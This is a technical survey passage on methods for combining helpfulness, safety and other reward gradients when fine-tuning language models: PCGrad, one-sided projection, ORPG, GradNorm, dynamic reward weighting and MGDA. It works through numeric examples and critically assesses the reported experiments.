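PCGrad also projects in some cases where the plain sum already improves both objectives. This happens when the helpfulness gradient is halved to $(2,-3)$, since the inner product is still negative. The projection raises the safety gain from 1 to 3.8. When the inner product is positive, PCGrad does not change the gradients, even if one is so long that it almost entirely determines the update.

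### Protecting one objective

A one-sided version of the rule projects only one of the two gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this version when fine-tuning a model on a user's task. If the task gradient conflicts with a safety-alignment gradient, the method removes the opposing part of the task gradient, then adds the alignment gradient multiplied by a constant $\rho$.

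The choice of which gradient to protect makes a large difference to the example pair:

| Update | Vector | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | (5, −4) | 44 | −3 |
| PCGrad | (7.22, −1.72) | 39.2 | 3.8 |
| One-sided, protecting safety | (6.6, −0.8) | 31.2 | 5 |
| One-sided, protecting helpfulness | (5.62, −4.92) | 52 | −4.2 |
| Safety gradient alone | (1, 2) | −8 | 5 |

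The protected objective gains exactly as much as it would from its own gradient, but the other objective is not guaranteed to improve. When the rule protects helpfulness, safety falls by more than it does with the plain sum, because the projection weakens the safety gradient while the full helpfulness gradient still works against safety. One-sided projection makes a model safer only if safety is the protected objective.

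The last row of the table shows a cruder rule that drops the unprotected gradient entirely during a conflict. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to combine supervised learning with GRPO for text classification. The model first writes a quick guess, then reasons, then gives a final answer. A supervised loss trains the guess, and the rewards train the rest. When the two gradients have a positive inner product, the trainer uses both. Otherwise it uses only the reinforcement learning gradient. This also discards the harmless perpendicular part of the supervised gradient, which one-sided projection would have kept.

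On SST-5, a five-class sentiment dataset, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.58% accuracy with GTA, compared with 60.72% with supervised training alone and 58.60% with GRPO alone. Zeng and colleagues also tried training the guess by reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy to 57.42%. They did not test GTA without the conflict rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

### Three or more objectives

With more than two objectives, PCGrad compares each objective's gradient with the original gradients of all the others, in random order. Whenever the gradient, as modified so far, conflicts with one of them, PCGrad projects out the opposing part. After processing every objective, it adds up the resulting gradients.

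PCGrad's result depends on the order of the projections. Suppose a third reward, for brevity, has gradient $(0,1)$. If PCGrad checks the helpfulness gradient $(4,-6)$ against safety first and brevity second, the gradient becomes $(5.6, 0)$. If brevity comes first, the result is $(4, 0)$, which no longer conflicts with safety, so PCGrad doesn't change it further. Helpfulness therefore contributes 40% more when safety comes first. If the other two gradients conflict with each other, a later projection can also restore a conflict that an earlier one removed.

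Shuffling the order treats all objectives alike on average. Yu and colleagues found that shuffling worked significantly better than a fixed order on a benchmark of 50 robot tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced CAGrad, takes this result as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

Some developers want a fixed order because their objectives have a natural ranking. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five types of reward to train a model to pick out and explain technical terms on product pages for the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their method ranks the objectives and, starting with the most important, converts their gradients into a set of perpendicular directions. It then rewrites the weighted sum of the gradients in terms of these directions.

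As published, this step does not change the update on its own. The perpendicular directions span the same space as the gradients, so splitting the sum of the gradients into components along them and adding the components returns the original sum. The directions affect the update only if a second mechanism limits how far it may go along each one.

The ablation fits this reading. Adding the projection step to GRPO raised completeness from 59.63% to 63.62% but lowered accuracy from 62.48% to 61.22%. Adding only the limits raised them to 90.16% and 72.81%, and adding both raised them to 93.37% and 74.62%. The small, mixed effect of the projection step probably comes from variation between training runs or a detail of the implementation. Mao and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.35 points, but they measured it across parts of the test set, so it does not show how much results vary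 between training runs.

### When PCGrad should help

Yu and colleagues presented PCGrad as a better way to optimise the summed objective. Their main convergence theorem covers two tasks with convex losses, but the losses of language models are not convex. Under the theorem's assumptions and with small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the best value of the sum or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. Yu and colleagues expect gradient noise to keep training from stopping at such a point. PCGrad is hard to analyse more generally because, as *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* points out, it has no clear objective at each step.

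A second theorem gives sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to beat one plain step on the summed objective. The curvature has to be high, the step has to be large, and the cosine has to satisfy

$$\cos\phi \;\le\; -\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}.$$

Two gradients of equal length satisfy this condition only when they are exactly opposite. The more their lengths differ, the milder the conflict can be. The example pair doesn't satisfy it, because its cosine of −0.50 is slightly above the threshold of −0.57.

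In the original experiments on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. An ordinary policy trained on all the tasks together learned fewer than half in each case. PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the update, so Yu and colleagues also tested each change alone. Changing only the direction worked less well than full PCGrad, and changing only the length worked much less well, about as well as GradNorm.

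Those results may not carry over to RLHF with two reward models. Each robot task had its own episodes, and in the pair Yu and colleagues examined closely, one task provided no reward signal early in training. In RLHF, helpfulness and safety models score the same responses, and nearly every response provides a learning signal for both objectives.

### A rule for gradients that agree

The most direct test of PCGrad with helpfulness and safety rewards comes from Fang and colleagues, who were mainly interested in gradients that do not conflict. Their method, ORPG, handles conflicting gradients with PCGrad if the two objectives have equal priority, and with one-sided projection if one has priority over the other. When the gradients agree, it partly evens out their influence.

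Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of the gradients, $u_1$ and $u_2$ their directions, and $S$ the length of $g_1 + g_2$. ORPG first builds a reference vector that replaces each length with its square root and then rescales the result to length $S$:

$$b = S\,\frac{\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2}{\|\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2\|}.$$

It then mixes this reference with the plain sum and restores the length:

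$$z = (1-\alpha)(g_1+g_2) + \alpha b, \qquad \alpha = 0.25\cos\phi, \qquad v = S\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

The closer the two directions are, the more the reference contributes, up to 25%. When they are at a right angle, the update is the plain sum, so it does not jump where the projection rule takes over.

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is $(9, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their lengths are 9 and 1 and their cosine is 0.6. The square roots reduce the ratio of lengths in the reference from 9 to 3, and the reference has a share of 15%. The plain sum $(9.6, 0.8)$ becomes about $(9.58, 0.99)$, which turns it by only 1.2 degrees. Safety's first-order gain rises by 2.3%, and helpfulness's falls by 0.2%. An ordinary weighted sum with 1.27 times as much weight on safety as on helpfulness would point in the same direction.

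### Helpfulness and safety without conflicts

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps, roughly one pass through about 51,000 prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Two 7-billion-parameter Safe RLHF-style models supplied the helpfulness and safety rewards. The evaluation used 512 held-out Alpaca prompts and over 8,000 each from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two safety-oriented datasets. The scores below are averages over the three datasets and three training runs. "Useful" and "Harmless" are the raw scores from the two reward models, and higher is better for both.

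| Update | Useful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO on the combined reward | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Rebalancing without projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Neither the PCGrad run nor the plain-sum run recorded a conflict in 100 steps, so PCGrad never projected a gradient and the two rows come from the same algorithm. PCGrad looks slightly better, but the differences of 0.019 and 0.015 are variation between runs, well below the standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09.

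The average cosine was about 0.69 in the first third of training and still 0.52 in the last third. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that training on helpfulness alone made Mistral-7B far less harmless, because fully trained models can show a trade-off even if the gradients conflict at fewer than half the steps. A policy can gain on both rewards for a long time before it has to give up one for the other, and 100 steps may have been too few to reach that point.

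The choice of prompts probably contributed too. In GRPO, each response adds a term $A_1 A_2 \|s\|^2$ to the inner product of the gradients, where $s$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. The term is positive whenever both rewards place the response on the same side of its group average. For an ordinary instruction, a clear and relevant answer tends to score well under both reward models. A few dangerous requests could produce strong disagreement, but PCGrad only uses each reward's gradient over a whole minibatch of 128 prompts, where the ordinary requests can easily outweigh the dangerous ones.

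Most of the improvement over PCGrad came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. Rebalancing raised Useful by about 0.35 and Harmless by 0.15, and adding projection raised them by another 0.026 and 0.045. In the runs with rebalancing, conflicts appeared late in training, affecting 19% of full ORPG's updates in the last third, and the average cosine fell to 0.27. Even with these conflicts to remove, projection helped much less than rebalancing.

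Some of ORPG's lead over GRPO doesn't come from either rule. Simply summing the separate gradients beat GRPO by 0.284 on Harmless, more than half of ORPG's total gain of 0.493. This gain probably comes from clipping separately and scaling the advantages differently. GDPO and GD²PO, two baselines that combine the rewards at the advantage level, scored only slightly above GRPO.

#### Does a small turn explain the gain?

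This gentle adjustment had a surprisingly large effect. When Fang and colleagues halved the reference's maximum share from the default 25% to 12.5%, the Useful score was 5.482, which kept over two thirds of the default's gain over PCGrad. A maximum of 50% gave 5.554. The default was the best of the five settings they tried on both scores. If they chose it after seeing these results, the headline figures are slightly inflated, but every setting beat PCGrad comfortably.

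They connect the gain to a stronger helpfulness signal. In the last 20 steps, the typical size of the helpfulness advantage was 0.887 with ORPG and 0.528 with PCGrad. But ORPG divides both advantages by the spread of their sum, so this number measures the spread in helpfulness relative to the combined spread. It would also rise if the harmlessness scores had stopped varying between responses, so it doesn't establish that the policy was receiving more information about helpfulness.

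A bigger problem is that the reward models used to train the policy also scored it. A policy that learned to exploit their errors would get higher helpfulness and safety scores without becoming more helpful or safer. The helpfulness–safety runs had no KL penalty to limit this. Human ratings or an unrelated judge model would help determine whether the policy actually improved.

The gains were also uneven. Compared with GRPO, ORPG raised the Harmless score by 0.85 on Alpaca, the source of the training prompts, and by 0.60 on HH-RLHF. The gain was smallest on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two datasets designed to test safety, where the score rose by only 0.03, from 6.938 to 6.972.

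The reported spread across ORPG's three runs is also puzzlingly small. On the 512 Alpaca prompts, the standard deviation of the average Useful score was 0.002. With one sampled answer per prompt, the scores of repeated answers to the same prompt would have to differ by only about 0.05 points, which is very little at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Either the trained policies had become nearly deterministic, perhaps by settling on a narrow style that the reward models score highly, or the reported spread understates the real variation.

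Finally, Fang and colleagues kept the weights on both rewards at 1. Rebalancing effectively gives more weight to the reward with the shorter gradient, so a fixed weighted sum with better weights might achieve much of the same gain with a single backward pass. These experiments can't rule that out, but they do show that PCGrad was not the source of the improvement.

### Correctness before brevity

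Fang and colleagues started their mathematics runs from the same model. In these runs, answering correctly had priority over staying within 4,000 tokens, so ORPG used one-sided projection to protect the correctness gradient when the two gradients conflicted. They used the same rebalancing rule as before.

They summarised the trade-off between accuracy and length with the hypervolume. They cut each response off at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded accuracy and average length at each limit. On a graph of accuracy against $1 - \text{length}/8192$, each limit gives a rectangle with those two values as its sides. The hypervolume is the area the three rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once.

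On the AIME 2024 competition problems, for example, the untrained model got 18.33%, 33.33% and 57.50% right at the three limits, with average lengths of 1,971, 3,571 and 5,761 tokens. The second sides of the rectangles are therefore 0.759, 0.564 and 0.297, and the hypervolume is

$$0.297 \times 0.575 + (0.564 - 0.297) \times 0.333 + (0.759 - 0.564) \times 0.183 \approx 0.296.$$

A model can increase its hypervolume by getting more answers right or by reaching them in fewer tokens. The results below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy and length measured at the 8,192-token limit.

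| Update | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 65.52 | 3,165 | 0.493 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.04 | 2,400 | 0.5236 |
| One-sided projection only | 66.15 | 2,448 | **0.5270** |
| Rebalancing only | 65.46 | 2,457 | 0.5203 |
| Full ORPG | **66.66** | 2,554 | 0.5226 |

The version with projection but no rebalancing had the best hypervolume, and rebalancing on its own was worse than the plain sum on all three measures. Full ORPG had the highest accuracy but gave longer answers. All of these differences are small, and the standard deviations are about 0.002 for hypervolume and 0.1 to 0.6 points for accuracy. Still, rebalancing showed no sign here of the large benefit it had with helpfulness and safety. That makes sense when one objective should take priority, because evening out the gradients can give the less important objective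 more influence.

The choice of advantages mattered more than the choice of gradient rule. GRPO on the combined reward reached only 60.69% accuracy, over 5 points below the plain sum of separate gradients, and cut the average response to 1,568 tokens. The ORPG variants compute the length advantage only among correct answers, so a wrong answer gets no credit for being short.

### Training runs with more conflict

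PCGrad made more difference in a system where one model has two roles. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by querying databases. In one role the model picks the relevant columns, and in the other it writes an SQL query using only those columns. Each role has its own prompts, responses and GRPO objective, and PCGrad combines the two gradients.

The full system answered 65.3% of questions correctly on the development set of BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases. Without PCGrad, it answered 63.2% correctly, slightly below the 63.6% the model had reached before reinforcement learning. Removing PCGrad hurt both skills, lowering accuracy from 72.9% to 69.2% when the model wrote queries from the correct columns, and from 64.2% to 60.7% when another model wrote queries from the columns the first model had picked. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop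 to interference between the two gradients.

This is better evidence for projection than the ORPG comparison, though it is not strong. With 1,534 questions, each overall score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the comparison gives one result per variant with no spread across training runs. The two roles also have a more complicated relationship than two reward models that score the same answer. They work on different text and affect each other's training data, since the columns chosen in one role become the input to the other.

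The gradient of a reward also often conflicts with that of the KL penalty, because the reward moves the policy away from the reference model and the penalty pulls it back. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, measured the two gradients while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In the middle and later feed-forward layers, the cosine between them stayed negative throughout.

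Qiang and colleagues object that PCGrad treats noisy estimates as if they were exact. A trainer estimates each gradient from a limited sample of responses, so an apparent conflict may be an accident of the batch, and full projection would then discard a useful signal. Their method, PCR, removes only a fraction of the conflicting part of the reward gradient:

$$\alpha = \frac{1/\sigma_K^2}{1/\sigma_r^2 + 1/\sigma_K^2},$$

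where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_K^2$ are the estimated variances of the reward and KL gradients. If the reward gradient is much noisier than the KL gradient, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and PCR behaves like one-sided projection. If the KL gradient is the noisier one, PCR removes very little.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PCR averaged 67.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.1% for GRPO and 66.5% for the best other baseline. PCR also did better than versions with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. That comparison leaves out $\alpha = 1$, which is full projection, so it doesn't directly test the objection to PCGrad.

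A falsely detected conflict does little damage anyway. If noise turns a true cosine of zero into −0.05, projection removes a component only 5% as long as the gradient. Because that component is perpendicular to what remains, the gradient's length falls by only about 0.1%. PCR would also need changes before it could combine helpfulness and safety rewards. Qiang and colleagues assume that the errors in the two gradients are independent, but two reward models that score the same responses share much of their sampling error.

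## Setting reward weights from gradient norms and training progress (GradNorm)

PCGrad leaves a dominant gradient unchanged when the two gradients don't conflict. GradNorm targets this imbalance by giving each objective a weight and adjusting the weights during training, so that the weighted gradients have similar lengths, with larger ones for objectives that lag behind. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues developed the method in *GradNorm* (2017) for vision networks that predict several things from one image, such as depth and surface orientation.

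### One update, step by step

GradNorm works with losses, which training lowers. Let $L_i$ be the loss for objective $i$, $n_i$ the length of its gradient, and $w_i$ its weight, which starts at 1. At each step, the trainer:

1. measures the weighted gradient lengths, $G_i = w_i n_i$, and takes their average, $\bar G$;
2. divides each loss by its value at the start of training, $\tilde L_i = L_i(t)/L_i(0)$, so that a higher ratio means slower progress;
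3. divides each ratio by the average ratio, which gives the relative rate $q_i$;
4. sets a target length of $\bar G\, q_i^{\alpha}$ for each weighted gradient;
5. moves the weights by gradient descent on $\sum_i |G_i - \bar G\, q_i^{\alpha}|$, holding the targets fixed;
6. rescales the weights to add up to the number of objectives, here 2, and updates the model along $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$.

Rescaling the weights stops them from acting as a second learning rate. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly GradNorm favours objectives that are training slowly. With $\alpha = 0$, GradNorm doesn't account for training progress and gives all the weighted gradients the same norm.

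In the earlier example, the helpfulness gradient $(4,-6)$ has length 7.21 and the safety gradient $(1,2)$ has length 2.24. With $\alpha = 0$, the weights settle at about 0.47 and 1.53, and the update is

$$w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 \approx (3.42,\ 0.21).$$

The update raises helpfulness by 12.4 and safety by 3.8 per unit of step size, without any projection. The sum of two equally long gradients is a direction that improves both objectives unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Compared with a PCGrad update of the same length, this update gains about twice as much safety and a third less helpfulness.

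The guarantee no longer holds once $\alpha$ is above zero. Suppose the helpfulness loss has fallen to 50% of its starting value and the safety loss to 90%. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the target gradient norm for safety is $(0.9/0.5)^{1.5} \approx 2.4$ times the target for helpfulness. Meeting these targets requires 7.8 times as much weight on safety as on helpfulness, but any ratio above 6.5 lowers helpfulness in this example.

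The weights also take time to settle. Chen and colleagues updated them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.025, which moves each weight by roughly 0.025 per step. A weight would take about 21 steps to fall from 1 to 0.47, and the update would still lower safety for the first nine.

### From vision networks to GRPO

Chen and colleagues' best evidence comes from NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. They trained 100 networks with random fixed weights for part of the usual schedule, and none matched GradNorm at the same point in training. They also averaged GradNorm's weights over a run and trained a new network with those averages. In the larger of their two architectures, the fixed averages did about as well as the changing weights. Depth error was 0.638 with the averages, 0.629 with changing weights and 0.658 with equal weights, and error in locating key points of the room was 7.69, 7.73 and 8.39,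 respectively. In the smaller architecture, changing weights were clearly better on both measures. At least some of GradNorm's benefit can therefore come from finding good constants. A developer could run it once, then train with the average weights and a single backward pass per step.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives pseudocode for GradNorm on top of GRPO. Each reward's loss is the value of its clipped surrogate. The trainer stores the first iteration's losses as $L_i(0)$, then follows the steps above.

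They set $\alpha$ to 1.5 and the weight learning rate to 0.025, the values that Chen and colleagues used on NYUv2. There is little reason to expect the same exponent to suit reward models, since Chen and colleagues used 0.12 for nearly identical toy tasks. The pseudocode also puts the KL penalty inside each gradient, so with two rewards and weights that sum to 2, the penalty counts twice.

### A surrogate loss does not measure progress

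In supervised learning, the loss ratio measures training progress. If a network's squared error in predicting depth has fallen to a third of its starting value, the network has learned something about depth. The value of a GRPO surrogate does not indicate learning in this way.

Right after sampling, every probability ratio equals 1, so the surrogate is simply the average advantage. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which makes that average zero. Four responses that score 2, 4, 4 and 6 give a surrogate of zero, and so do four that score 102, 104, 104 and 106. The gradient is generally not zero, because the advantages multiply a different vector for each response. (If the trainer averages over tokens rather than responses, long responses count for more, and the surrogate can differ from zero when reward is correlated with length.)

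Further updates on the same batch raise the surrogate slightly. If the ratios for the worst and best of the four responses move to 0.98 and 1.02, it becomes

$$\frac{-1.41 \times 0.98 + 1.41 \times 1.02}{4} \approx 0.014.$$

This number reflects how far the policy has moved since sampling, and the next batch resets it to zero. The KL term doesn't help, because it is also zero when training starts from the reference model.

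$L_i(0)$ is therefore zero or close to it, and the loss ratio divides one tiny number by another. The result can be very large or negative, and a negative number has no real 1.5th power. Lu and Jiang's pseudocode has no rule for these cases. In their comparison, accuracy still fell under GradNorm on some models, but these problems make the comparison a weak test of balancing objectives by progress.

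#### Better measures of progress

The trainer already has the mean reward of each batch, which does measure progress. Dividing it by its starting value would not work for an ordinary reward model, though, because the scores have no meaningful zero. Distance to a target $c_i$ avoids this problem:

$$\tilde L_i = \frac{c_i - \bar r_i(t)}{c_i - \bar r_i(0)},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the mean reward. This starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the target, so the trainer needs to hold it slightly above zero after that. Lu and Jiang used similar distances in two other methods. Their Lagrangian method raises a reward's weight while its mean is below a chosen target, such as 0.9 for clarity. Their version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which concentrates on objectives far from their best values, uses the gap between the mean and the highest return so far.

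The fixed zero of a Safe RLHF cost model is a more natural target for safety than the harmlessness score that Mistral-7B reached when trained on safety alone. If that score were the target, safety would seem to lag for as long as the model stayed useful, and GradNorm would keep pushing the model towards refusal.

GradNorm also tends to keep raising the weights of tasks that stop improving. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in an experiment on photographs of faces, where the classifiers for glasses and head pose got stuck predicting the most common answer. A reward with an unreachable target would cause the same problem, and capping its weight would limit the damage. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, caps the weight on its diversity reward because too much pressure for diversity can make the model invent unrelated objects. It sets that weight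 based on the share of outputs that fall below a minimum level of diversity.

*SAW* (2026) tracks each reward's coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean). In an equal-weight GRPO run on tool use, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. The coefficient works well for rewards with a fixed zero, such as a correctness score between 0 and 1. With an ordinary reward model, the mean can pass through zero and make the coefficient arbitrarily large.

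### How reward scale enters

Doubling every helpfulness score doubles the centred advantages and therefore $g_1$, which has the same effect in a weighted sum as doubling the weight on helpfulness. Two reward models seldom have the same scale, because a model trained on clear-cut comparisons learns larger score differences than one trained on close ones.

GradNorm with $\alpha = 0$ corrects for this. Once the weights have adjusted, the update points in the same direction as before the doubling. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two toy regression tasks that differed mainly in the scale of their outputs, 1 for one task and 100 for the other. With equal weights, the large-scale task kept the other from learning, and GradNorm largely fixed the problem. (ORPG's square-root rule evens out gradient lengths only partly, and Li and colleagues' method also rescales gradients before combining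 them.)

Norm-based weighting is thus partly a correction for badly calibrated rewards. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, takes less compute because it removes the scale without a second backward pass. *What to Edit Next* normalises its five rewards this way so that one with large values cannot dominate the others. GRPO's single division does not remove differences in scale between rewards, because it shrinks each reward's advantages by the same factor. *APEX* (2026) points out that the more widely spread reward can then dominate, and that changing the weights during training also changes the size of the whole update.

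Separate normalisation does not make the two gradients equally long. If a reward's high-scoring responses have a lot in common, their contributions to the gradient reinforce one another, while contributions from an erratic reward mostly cancel. Sampling noise obscures this difference by lengthening both estimates. If the true lengths are 3 and 1 and noise adds a perpendicular component of length 4 to each, the measured lengths are 5 and about 4.1. GradNorm would then correct for a ratio of about 1.2 when the true ratio is 3.

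A short gradient may also mean that a reward has little left to gain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows that for a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO's normalisation divides a prompt's gradient by $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the policy's chance of success. This doubles the gradient when $P$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by about 10 when $P$ is 0.99. Equalising gradient lengths similarly gives extra weight to a safety reward that is already near its ceiling. GradNorm relies on the progress term to counteract this, so a meaningless loss ratio does more harm.

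### Giving more weight to the longer gradient

Lu and colleagues' dynamic reward weighting does nearly the opposite of GradNorm. For two rewards, its gradient-based version computes

$$I_i = g_i^\top (g_1 + g_2), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp(\tau I_i),$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how fast they move. $I_i$ is the first-order gain that objective $i$ would get from the plain sum of the gradients, and it includes the squared length of $g_i$. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most improve the unweighted total at the next step, with a penalty for changing the weights too much. They interpret a long gradient as a sign that the model still has a lot to learn about that objective.

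This rule can make a conflict worse. In the example pair, $I_1$ is 44 and $I_2$ is −3. With $\tau = 0.01$, one update moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.38 for safety, which doubles the first-order loss of safety from 1.5 to 3.0. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio of the weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough, but one weight can still be much larger than the other.

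The main tests trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of competition problems, with three rule-based rewards of 0 or 1. Responses earned the accuracy reward for a correct answer, the conciseness reward for being shorter than the running average, and the clarity reward for including explicit reasoning steps. The results below are for GRPO, and each figure is an average over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front. Fixed weights are listed in the order accuracy, conciseness, clarity.

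| Weights | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Clarity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic | 83.6 | 650 | 98.0 |
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6 | 831 | 94.8 |
| Fixed and equal | 83.0 | 861 | 96.0 |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5 | 842 | 95.0 |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, separate experiment | 83.7 | 650 | 97.0 |

Dynamic weighting has little advantage over the fixed weights in the last row, which come from another experiment in the same work, although it looks much better than the three fixed settings that Lu and colleagues compare it with. The separate experiment used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, while the dynamic method used a decaying rate and effectively no clipping. With RLOO, another policy-gradient algorithm, the same fixed weights in the separate experiment gave 83.0% accuracy in 565 tokens, compared with 82.0% in 701 tokens for dynamic weighting,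 but scored 1.3 points lower on clarity. The training settings may matter more than whether the weights change during training.

The separate experiment also gives a rough idea of the noise. It tested a method that multiplies all the rewards by a common factor, which grows when the model extends the Pareto front. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor, so under GRPO this method should be identical to fixed weights. Yet their results differed by up to 1.8 points in accuracy and up to 82 tokens in length.

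Dynamic weighting needed about 10% fewer steps but probably did not save time. GRPO runs with separate gradients averaged 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the common-factor method, which does not need separate gradients.

Lu and colleagues also report better trade-offs on algebra problems, on three other model families, and on SafeSQL, where a model writes database queries that must return correct results and resist injection attacks. Of these tests, SafeSQL is the closest to combining helpfulness and safety, but none of them used learned reward models. On Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortening responses reduced accuracy, and dynamic weighting helped little.

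Lu's later work with Jiang found almost no difference between dynamic weights and equal fixed weights. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy over three runs each averaged 36.1% with dynamic weights and 35.9% with fixed ones. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the models satisfied 70.7% of the constraints with dynamic weights and 69.3% with fixed ones, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4 points respectively.

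## The minimum-norm direction that improves every reward (MGDA)

GradNorm and dynamic reward weighting can both produce a step that raises one reward and lowers the other. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) rules this out to first order. It finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest norm, and a step in that direction improves every objective unless the policy is already at a Pareto stationary point. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) developed the method for design problems with several criteria. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. Li and colleagues built on it for RLHF in Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO).

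### The shortest average of the gradients

For two rewards, MGDA solves

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\ \|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\|^2.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the average moves along the line segment from $g_2$ to $g_1$. The update $v$ is the point on that segment closest to the origin. With more than two rewards, the possible averages fill the convex hull of the gradients, and $v$ is the point in the hull closest to the origin.

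To see why $v$ improves both objectives, start at $v$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards either gradient $g_i$. The new point is still an average of the gradients, so it cannot be shorter than $v$. Its squared length is

$$\|v\|^2 + 2t\, v^\top(g_i - v) + t^2\|g_i - v\|^2.$$

When $t$ is tiny, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the middle term cannot be negative. This means that

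$$g_i^\top v \ \ge\ \|v\|^2.$$

Every objective therefore gains at least $\|v\|^2$ per unit of step size. If $v$ is zero, the weighted gradients cancel, so the policy is at a Pareto stationary point and MGDA stops. Désidéri proved that MGDA converges to such a point when the objectives are smooth and the gradients are exact.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the closed form that Sener and Koltun use:

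$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)^\top g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{b-d}{a+b-2d},$$

which the trainer clips to the range from 0 to 1. For the example pair $g_1 = (4,-6)$ and $g_2 = (1,2)$, the weight on helpfulness is $13/73$, or about 0.18, and the update is

$$v = \tfrac{13}{73}(4,-6) + \tfrac{60}{73}(1,2) \approx (1.53,\ 0.58).$$

Helpfulness and safety each gain 2.68 per unit of step size. The gains are equal because $v$, the shortest vector from the origin to the line between the gradients, is perpendicular to $g_1 - g_2$ and so has the same inner product with both gradients.

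MGDA also has a second description, which *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) takes as its starting point. In ascent notation, the update solves

$$\max_v\ \Big[\min_i\, g_i^\top v - \tfrac12\|v\|^2\Big].$$

MGDA maximises the smallest gain while penalising the length of the step. Among all steps of the same length, its step does the most for whichever objective gains least. The table compares MGDA with the earlier rules on the example pair, with every update scaled to length 1.

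| Update | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 6.87 | −0.47 |
| PCGrad | 5.28 | 0.51 |
| GradNorm with $\alpha = 0$, settled weights | 3.62 | 1.12 |
| MGDA | 1.64 | 1.64 |

With three or more rewards there is no simple formula, so Sener and Koltun use an iterative solver, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It starts from equal weights and finds the objective that would gain least from the current average. It then shifts weight towards that objective, using the two-gradient formula to decide how much, and repeats until the weights settle. The solver needs only the Gram matrix. (PAMA poses a similar minimum-norm problem on the advantages instead of the gradients.)

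MGDA has no setting for how much the developer values each reward. It can stop at any Pareto stationary point, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* criticizes it for giving the developer no control over which one it reaches. Two runs from different starting policies could stop at quite different balances between helpfulness and safety.

### Equal gains favour the shorter gradient

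An equal gain on two rewards means little if the rewards use different scales. Suppose a developer who wants more helpfulness doubles every helpfulness score, changing its gradient from $(2,-3)$ to $(4,-6)$. This doubles the influence of helpfulness in a weighted sum but reduces it in MGDA. MGDA's weight on the helpfulness gradient falls from 0.35 to 0.18 and, for a step of fixed length, helpfulness measured in its original units improves 40% more slowly. Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection in *Follow the bisector*, noting that multiplying one loss by a large factor substantially changes MGDA's direction without moving the Pareto front.

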